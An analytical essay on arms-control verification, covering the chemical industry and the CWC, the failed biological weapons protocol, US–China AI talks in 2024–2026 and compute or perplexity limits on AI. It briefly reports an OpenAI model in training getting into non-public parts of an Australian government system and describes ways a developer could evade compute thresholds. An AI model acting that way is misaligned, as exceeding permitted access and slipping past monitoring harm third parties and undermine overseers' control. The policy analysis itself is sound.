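| Schedule 1: weapon agents and their last ingredients, with little or no civilian use | 24 hours | Set for each site |
| Schedule 2: other key ingredients, with some civilian use | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: older agents and ingredients that industry uses in bulk | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals in large amounts | 120 hours | 24 hours |

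### Why chemical makers joined the talks

Part of the American chemical industry made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The industry's attitude changed during the Vietnam War, when napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange damaged its reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned over 90 percent of the country's production capacity, began to support a ban on chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the companies no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also expected to do better by helping to write a treaty than by leaving it to diplomats, and they knew that opposing a ban would look very bad.

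Their views mattered more after 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its territory and a treaty seemed close. That October the association's board formally endorsed one, with conditions. Bernauer (1990) reports in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that the board wanted protection for trade secrets, opposed widening the planned inspections, and said no routine system could be foolproof. Executives from ten large companies began meeting regularly with American officials, and industry representatives from several countries met the negotiators in Geneva.

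The companies worried most about trade secrets. Most basic chemical recipes are public, so a firm's advantage often lies in small improvements in yield or purity. A trained engineer could read a reaction's temperature and pressure from an instrument panel and identify suppliers from container labels. Residue in a valve might reveal what else the plant made.

### One position in Canberra

In March 1989 Australia and the United States announced a conference of governments and chemical companies to discuss the trade in weapon ingredients. Many developing countries saw export controls as a way to hold back their industries, so Australia changed the conference's topic to support for the treaty under negotiation. Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40* describes the conference as an attempt to break a technical impasse in the negotiations, which fits the conference that took place better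 than the one first proposed.

About 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra from September 18 to 22, 1989. The industry representatives spoke for about 95 percent of the world's chemical production and pledged to "work actively with governments to achieve a global ban on chemical weapons." Australia's chief industry delegate, Tom Reynolds, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, that the global industry had never before made a joint statement on anything. Companies had previously disagreed about inspections. Those in poorer countries, which feared that a ban would hinder economic development, were the last to sign on. The statement asked for a treaty that protected free trade in chemicals for peaceful use.

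The conference also led to a permanent industry forum in Geneva, so the negotiators had one body to ask about factories. Bernauer also expected such contacts to remove possible opposition before national parliaments voted on the treaty.

### An engineer plays the spy

Governments and companies tested the inspection rules at real plants before the treaty was finished. Australia had produced a paper on a trial at a chemical plant by June 1986, according to a catalog kept by CBW Events. West Germany held a trial on February 9, 1989, at a plant that made several products, according to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). The Conference on Disarmament papers also list later reports on a Yugoslav trial and a second West German one. The American manufacturers' association held seven trials, according to a Clinton White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists posted as *Industry,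 business support CWC*.

The third American trial took place at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. The inspection team included a Monsanto engineer, unfamiliar with the plant, whose job was to steal its secrets. In two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading records, the engineer learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The test made spying easier than normal, because the engineer had no inspection duties and was supervised less closely than the rest of the team. Still, it confirmed that the companies' fear was reasonable and showed that a plant needed to protect its equipment and records.

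In the second American trial, the company had already put a locked container on the site for drawings and documents that inspectors might need on a later visit. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential papers. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, adds that several countries' trial reports stressed that cooperation between inspectors and plant staff was important for settling disputes about secrecy.

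### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors check one thing while the site's owner keeps other things covered. Much of the early work on it concerned military secrets. Britain suggested that a country facing a surprise inspection could offer alternatives to full entry, such as a view from outside or samples taken around the building. Britain then held four trials at military sites, where inspectors chose at random which parts to see, and concluded that inspectors could do their job even where nuclear weapons were stored.

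Random selection works because a cheater cannot know which bunkers inspectors will open. Suppose a base has 100 bunkers, 10 of them hide chemical weapons, and inspectors may open 10 chosen at random. They have about a two in three chance of finding at least one hidden store, while 90 bunkers stay closed.

Factory managers can cover equipment, switch off computers and plan an inspection route that avoids unrelated work. If they keep inspectors out of a room, they have to address the inspectors' concerns in some other way. Companies can also ask inspectors to analyze samples on site and report only whether a chemical covered by the treaty is present, so that the inspectors don't learn the recipe. The Office of Technology Assessment says that negotiators included protections of this kind at industry's request.

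These arrangements work well enough for routine inspections. In 2018 the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, conducted 299 inspections and staff rotations at 276 sites in 45 countries, not counting its work in Syria and Iraq (OPCW, 2019). But no country requested a surprise "challenge" inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how managed access would work against a government with something to hide.

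### Did industry weaken the rules?

An industry that helps write its own inspection rules has a reason to make them easy. ICCA, the industry's international council, describes the industry as both subject to verification and a partner to governments, a combination critics have reason to dislike. The American industry association wanted firms to report production in broad ranges instead of exact figures, which makes missing material harder to notice. The treaty allows ranges for individual Schedule 3 sites. European manufacturers wanted an additional kind of inspection to look only for Schedule 1 chemicals, but most Western governments thought this would be too narrow.

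Greco also warned against giving secrecy too much weight. He pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had protected companies' information well but faced growing complaints that it revealed too little about the spread of nuclear weapons. He wrote this in November 1991, a few months after inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi nuclear program that the agency's ordinary checks had missed.

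The companies look better in the record of the final negotiations. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections of every plant able to make weapon agents or their ingredients, a much larger group than the negotiators had planned to cover. The proposal partly served the companies' own interests. Most plants handling the listed chemicals were in the West, so broader inspections would have spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. They would also have made cheating in an ordinary factory riskier.

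Governments then narrowed the proposal. The American government liked it until officials realized that it would open some highly sensitive military facilities to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted fewer of their plants covered. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that American negotiators often cited companies' secrets when protecting military secrets was a much greater problem, which suggests that officials sometimes used industry as an excuse.

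The best-known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, such as Syria's use of sarin, came from government programs, so they are poor evidence of whether the treaty's rules for factories are too weak.

### A trade reason to ratify

Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention must restrict trade in some listed chemicals with countries that do not, so companies in a country that stayed out would lose customers. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year of American chemical trade was at risk. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment described the industry's support as conditional, but by 1997 the association's president, Fred Webber, was writing to senators of "unconditional support," according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*.

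Webber testified for the treaty that April and told senators that the industry had put the inspection rules through "live-fire tests over and over again." This was stronger evidence than a forecast, and it came from people whose own plants would be inspected. Some business witnesses, including the publisher Steve Forbes, testified against the treaty. Opponents also claimed that a federation of small businesses was on their side, but the federation denied it. The White House expected the treaty to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, of which about 140 would receive routine inspections.

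The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997, five days before it took effect. The treaty also had private supporters other than companies. Trapp (2012), in *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that civil society played a very important role in framing the ban and actively supported the negotiations.

### The biological experts

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not provide for inspections. Governments accepted this partly because their armies saw little use for germs, whose effects in battle seemed unpredictable. The Soviet Union then built a large secret program, which Russia admitted in 1992. By then the treaty's members had asked a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint.

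VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, and assessed 21 measures. Some of these could be done from a distance, such as government declarations, satellite pictures and surveys of scientific publications. Others required access to a site, including interviews, audits, sampling and medical examinations of staff. The experts listed the strengths and weaknesses of each measure and then considered combinations. They concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could increase confidence that countries were complying.

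The experts left the political questions to formal talks on a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty. Unlike the scientists at Geneva in 1958, they did not choose a threshold for their governments. The protocol talks began in 1995, with Tóth again as chair.

### Why the drug makers resisted

The simple yes-or-no test is much less useful for biological weapons. A dangerous bacterium that an inspector finds may be there for vaccine work, and some such bacteria live naturally in soil. Measuring quantities helps less, because living organisms multiply and a cheater can regrow a destroyed stock. Sampling is also riskier for companies. A swab from a fermenter, the tank in which microbes grow, can pick up living cells of the strain that makes a company's product, and a competitor who obtained them could grow more.

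Daley notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. One draft of the protocol would have required some plants to declare themselves if their fermenters had a combined capacity of at least 100 or 1,000 liters, with the threshold still undecided. Even the higher threshold would have included many small breweries. Inspectors could then have visited declared sites occasionally without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

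The American drug makers' association opposed routine visits and preferred inspections only where there was a specific suspicion. Its members had a lot to lose, since each new drug that reached the market in the 1980s had taken about 12 years and $194 million (in 1990 dollars) to develop. A visit might also make the public think a vaccine plant was under suspicion. Supporters of the protocol replied that the chemical treaty already covered the drug industry, and that British practice inspections in the early 1990s had suggested managed access could protect secrets at biological sites as well.

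The drug companies' association backed the chemical treaty in 1997. Some American companies also let British regulators inspect the plants where they made injectable drugs for sale in Britain, and paid for the visits. Those companies stood to gain a market, received a month or two of notice, and could stop the regulators from releasing information. But the protocol offered the drug companies no comparable reward. They also seem never to have gone through a series of trials with their own government like the one that reassured American chemical makers.

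### The American rejection

Tóth produced a compromise text in the spring of 2001. On July 25 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the United States could not support it even with changes. He argued that it would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk and do little to catch cheaters.

Military secrecy probably mattered at least as much as trade secrets. Governments study germs to defend against them, and some of that work looks like weapons research. Declaring such work could also show an enemy which diseases a country was unprepared for. In September 2001 reporters revealed secret American biodefense projects, including a model of a Soviet germ bomb. That spring, the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* had noted that President George W. Bush and his advisers were generally skeptical of multilateral arms control.

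Countries also disagreed about export controls. Iran, China and others wanted the protocol to limit Western restrictions on sales of organisms and equipment, but Western governments wanted to keep the restrictions. The same dispute had nearly spoiled the Canberra conference.

Support from the drug makers would have removed one of the reasons Mahley gave for rejecting the text, but it probably would not have saved the protocol. Their resistance also harmed the protocol, because American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits during the talks, partly to protect companies. Supporters of the protocol complained that Washington was rejecting the text for weaknesses it had asked for. The complaint was fair, though a government can reasonably decide that rules its industry will tolerate are too weak to be worth having. The Biological Weapons Convention still had no standing system of international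 verification in August 2026, when Daley wrote about it.

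## US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, but reached no agreement. They did not hold another official dialogue on the subject for more than two years, and by then trade and finance officials had taken over from the diplomats.

| Meeting | Led by | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | Separate summaries, no joint statement |
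| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
| New York, September 2026 | Bessent and Greer; He Lifeng | Preparatory talks on the dialogue and an alert system |
| Washington, September 2026 | Trump and Xi | Dialogue and incident channel announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | "Minimum guardrails," without published terms |

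### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, had agreed to the talks in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led a large US delegation. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The science, industry and planning ministries and the internet regulator attended in support.

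In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI. By this account, the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account, saying the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

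The newspaper does not name the four, and the former officials it quotes by name are American. The Chinese version comes mainly from Beijing's official summary, which called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and recorded strong objections to American pressure on China's AI industry. The American summary called them "candid and constructive" and raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Neither government announced a joint project or a rule.

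In Geneva in 2024, the US and China had not agreed on what question their experts were there to answer, whereas the two sides in the 1958 talks on nuclear testing had at least agreed to ask whether instruments could detect a test.

### The nuclear statement

Six months later, at their last meeting, in Lima, Peru, Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the agreement was "a breaking of the seal." In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, published in January 2026, Sullivan (2026) called it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

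The deal's wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the newspaper's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. A computer could still interpret the radar data or recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to choose might rely on it heavily. The United States, Britain and France had publicly made a broader promise in 2022, which also covered actions that inform a nuclear decision.

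The statement has no provision for checking compliance, and it is hard to see how one would work, since the evidence would be inside the other side's command system. The leaders therefore needed little from technical experts. The lack of compliance checks probably made agreement easier, but it also limits the statement's value.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. For the next year the two governments mostly argued about chips.

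### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about Mythos in Washington and Beijing prompted quiet talks about reviving an emergency channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met the heads of large American banks, learned how vulnerable the banks were, and begun pressing inside the government for reviews of new models.

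Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue. The White House did not formally announce the agreement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, but that these were "a little hard" to agree on while the countries were competing. Bessent wanted a narrower protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups.

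Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said just before the summit that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a channel for talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

Some former officials supported talks for reasons that would not reassure Beijing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy there, argued that the United States needs to see where China is going with AI and where it is vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a reasonable motive for a diplomat or intelligence officer, but if each side comes to find the other's weaknesses, each has good reason to tell its experts to say very little.

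### The trade negotiators take over

The next official discussion of AI took place in New York on September 20, as part of a round of trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer led the American side, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent told reporters that the two sides had discussed setting up a formal dialogue, according to Mueller's *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism.

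Bessent is a former hedge fund manager, and He Lifeng is an economic planner. Public accounts name no technical expert on either side, though trade delegations are large and may have included some. The two men had regular contact and enough authority to make a deal, which the Geneva delegations lacked.

The drawback is that Bessent and He also bargain over tariffs and chips, which makes it easier to propose trading chips for safety promises. Singer wants Washington to refuse any such trade, as it did in 2024. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied these talks at the research group GovAI, thinks disputes over export controls should stay in the economic channels, separate from AI safety.

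Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese state news agency's account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and that humans should keep control of AI. Late the next day, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting "SI incidents." The next exchange was due by November.

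The terminology is also in dispute. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability, but Trump uses it for all AI, and on September 29 he ordered the American government to do the same. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term, but China's foreign ministry calls the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue," according to EconoTimes.

### What is an incident?

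Neither government has publicly defined "incident". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House announcement did not define it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that amount to national security threats, but that leaves open what counts as a threat.

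Two events from 2026 show how much a definition would have to settle. In June an OpenAI model undergoing training and evaluation got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. Because the victim was a third country, it is unclear whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing. In the other event, American forces prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly reported that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer caught the mistake just in time. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television program with an obvious interest in telling this story, relayed it from CNN. The ship incident was the more dangerous of the two, although no model escaped anyone's control.

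An alert would also have to explain what happened. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign network on its own, the break-in can look exactly like an attack by a foreign government. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side might mistake a technical accident for an attack. Seismologists had a similar problem telling earthquakes from bombs, but they could record the tremors themselves. The records of what an AI agent did usually belong to the company that ran it, so the company's engineers will often know what happened before either government does.

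A vague definition has some advantages. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and left it to the leaders to decide when to use it. A strict list of reportable incidents could give a government an excuse to keep quiet about anything not on the list. But both leaders knew they were in a crisis in 1962, whereas with AI, one government may know nothing until the other chooses to tell it.

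An AI hotline also depends on the other side answering. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel cites this as a warning about any AI hotline.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the round due in November happened as a separate meeting. On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

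Bessent said on November 10 that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plans did not list this exchange. Neither side's public account of the leaders' meeting on November 19 mentions a separate session or a delegation of specialists, so that meeting may have been all the two governments intended.

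It is also unclear who staffs the channel or whether it is operating. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it was already running. In November, Bessent still described the two countries as setting it up.

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ in substance, and the public has no agreed record to check them against. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the interview reported by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he applied this first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations. The difference is large, because an army makes thousands of small decisions a day and software already helps with many of them. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers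 an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention military decisions.

The chip disputes that had dominated the Geneva talks also remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

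### The unofficial talks

Private experts held discussions while the governments were mostly not talking. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel. One of the oldest began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution in Washington and a security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its participants have worked on a shared glossary and ways to rank AI risks by severity. In 2020 Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who then ran Brookings, published an essay urging their governments to discuss limits on military AI.

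The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists, began in England in October 2023 and continued in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Geneva talks. In Beijing the participants signed a statement of "red lines," agreeing that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about these abilities. The signers included the Canadian Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

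There is little evidence that the experts' proposals reached the negotiators. Some official language resembles them, but it has other likely sources. The American promise about nuclear weapons dates from at least 2022, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, already demanded that AI remain under human control. Fu Ying's career suggests that the Tsinghua group had a way to reach the foreign ministry, but it doesn't show that the group influenced the ministry. Kimmel still wants both governments to get closer to the unofficial talks, which implies that they are not very close now.

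Kimmel also compared the views of seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks. Participants rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance that governments could make real progress on them. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

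A sample of thirteen people, most of them Kimmel's own contacts, can't settle much. People who volunteer for unofficial talks also tend to think talking works. Still, the former officials had seen China suspend talks on military affairs and climate in 2022 over a congressional visit to Taiwan, and had seen a 2015 promise on commercial hacking collapse partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A scientist who knows which risks are worst may not know which of them a Chinese delegation is able to discuss.

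### Dialogue or governance

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wants to keep the talks limited. He wrote in late September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control." On September 28 the Chinese foreign ministry said that it was ready to keep talking to Washington but that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

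Kratsios's worry has some basis, since Beijing would like the larger arrangement that he opposes. But two governments can set up an incident channel or exchange testing methods without the United Nations. The more practical objection is that Beijing might out-bargain Washington. The Los Angeles Times notes that in earlier talks, such as those on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, Beijing pleaded that it was behind and won concessions that Washington came to regret. Even some people at Anthropic, which favors diplomacy, fear that China could use talks to hamper American companies. Industry insiders have advised the administration to pursue narrow deals on specific risks, like the nuclear statement. Such deals would give China less room to do this.

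### Why Geneva produced so little

Singer's explanation, that the delegations did not match, is correct but incomplete. The American specialists had no real counterparts, so the two sides could not produce even the modest results that sometimes come out of a failed meeting, such as the list of improvements that the scientists of 1959 agreed on despite their quarrels.

China could have sent a scientist who took runaway AI seriously, since Yao had signed the red lines in Beijing only two months earlier. It did send officials from its science and industry ministries, but kept them in a supporting role. If Yao had gone to Geneva under the same instructions, he would have been in the position of the Soviet scientists of 1959, who could follow the American evidence but could not accept what it implied.

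The two sides' conflicting aims explain more. China wanted chips, which the United States would not discuss giving up, and the Americans wanted attention paid to a danger that Chinese leaders considered distant. Sullivan thinks that Xi and his foreign minister accepted the need for cooperation but saw it as a slow process. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested as they claimed. He says that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China's leading laboratories were behind because they lacked computing power. If he is right, the officials who called the risks academic may have been bargaining. The American election, less than six months away, also gave Beijing a reason to wait.

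Distrust was certainly present, and Sullivan says the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. It also affected how they heard the experts, because a warning that advanced AI is dangerous sounds different coming from a government that is withholding the chips needed to build it. Distrust alone can't explain the result, since the same two governments reached the nuclear statement six months later, but that statement didn't require either side to make concessions or admit inspectors. Distrust seems to matter most when an agreement requires concessions or verification.

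Mythos apparently did more than any expert's briefing to change minds in 2026. Sullivan thinks China's sense of urgency has risen since Geneva, and the technical gap between the two sides has also narrowed. Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. American and Chinese specialists would now have findings to compare if their governments brought them together. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

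## Proposed limits on AI development and the companies' scientists

American and Chinese specialists can compare findings only if they measure the same thing. In the test-ban talks, negotiators argued about how small an explosion they could detect, but everyone accepted kilotons as the measure. AI has no agreed equivalent. Many proposals would limit or monitor training compute, the total calculation used to train a model. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, suggested limiting how well a model predicts text. The people who understand both measures best work for the companies that the limits would restrain.

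### What a compute rule would count

Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. The agreement would ban undeclared or unmonitored runs of that size, but it would not cap anything, so either side could keep building stronger models as long as it declared its large runs and allowed them to be monitored. Daley thinks even this modest agreement is possible only if neither country expects a short lead to become a permanent one. A country that expected to gain a permanent lead would not want to give its rival any warning.

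National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A joint technical body would compare these records with lists of who holds which chips. If the two did not match, the body could ask for managed access, the limited kind of inspection that chemical companies accepted.

The size of a large training run makes this plausible. AI safety laws in California and New York use 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as their threshold for the most advanced models. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second. A run at the threshold would then take about 1.16 million chip-days, which is about 116 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips or 12 days on 100,000. Clusters like these need a lot of electricity and cooling, and the chips come from a supply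 chain that few companies control.

By the same arithmetic, inspectors might have little time. Daley points out that if they discover a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model, they learn of it too late to give warning. A run on 100,000 chips would take less than two weeks, whereas the 2015 Iran deal aimed to give governments a year's warning. Inspectors would have to receive records during training, and the two countries would have to agree beforehand on how to respond to a violation.

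### What the monitors would learn

A satellite photograph of a data center doesn't show what the chips are doing. The same cluster may train a model, run a commercial product or analyze intelligence. To tell these apart, monitors would want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and perhaps what program they are running. Those facts would also show how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do secret work and how a company organizes its most valuable process. Even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could store the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

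Engineers are looking for ways to prove compliance without revealing other information. Chips could use cryptography to show how much work they have done without revealing the program they ran. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced the leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it conjecture that such methods would hold up against a hostile state. He fears a vicious circle in which the more a monitor can infer, the less data a country will want to hand over, and the remaining doubt gives opponents of an agreement a reason to demand more access. It is hard to know how serious this problem would be without trying it, so Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies to test candidate systems together before governments commit to positions.

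Compute appeals to verifiers because it is physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument that can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, conclude that AI researchers should help lead arms control research.

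### Models that slip under the threshold

Counting calculations works only as long as the count indicates what a model can do, and that link is weakening. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used fewer than 10^26 calculations, often far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet, notes that these models were therefore below the threshold in the California and New York laws.

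A reporting threshold based on training calculations can miss capable models, mainly because algorithms improve. If a new method cuts the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability to a third, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 calculations takes about 0.7 × 10^26, and its maker no longer has to declare it. Developers can also get more out of a finished model, without a new training run, by letting it calculate for longer before it answers. A cheater could split one run among several companies or countries to keep each part below the threshold.

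Regulators could lower the threshold, and Anthropic has been asking them since June 2026 to set it at 10^25. But in the example above, 1,000 chips could complete a run of that size in 116 days, so inspectors would have to watch many more sites, including smaller ones. Similarly, a lower threshold in 1958 would have required hundreds more listening posts. Daley therefore defends compute as a useful warning sign for the near future, but expects that governments would have to keep changing what they monitor.

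Michaela Dodge, a researcher at a conservative defense institute, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, consider the whole approach a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help design a protein in the evening, and nothing in the inventory changes. They also expect that China would sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts made American companies obey. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section that contains the argument about counting.)

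Dodge and Hochberg's point is a good one against any rule about what models may be used for. It is weaker against counting chips, because they want strict export controls to keep those same chips from China, including controls on chips already sold. To enforce those controls, governments would need to know where the chips are, which is much of what Daley's monitors would need to know. But the cases of smuggling and cloud rental that Dodge and Hochberg cite suggest that any inventory drawn up today would have large gaps.

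### Measuring how well a model predicts

Pachocki's measure would avoid the problem of better algorithms because it is based on the trained model, regardless of what went into making it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text, often a word or part of one. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model still is about the next token.

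Suppose a model reads four tokens and, before seeing each one, gives the correct token a probability of 50, 80, 25 and 40 percent respectively. The product of these is 0.04, and its fourth root, about 0.447, is the model's typical probability for the correct token. Perplexity is 1 divided by that, or 2.24, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which here is 0.80. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

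In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers agree on "common limits," based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. The fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

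Pachocki chose perplexity because it summarizes a broad range of abilities in one number, it stays informative after models reach the top score on ordinary tests, and a company can measure it before the later and possibly riskier stages of training. Models might reach the first limit soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's newest unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the newer rate, or about a year and a half at the older one. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI, suspects that some of the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

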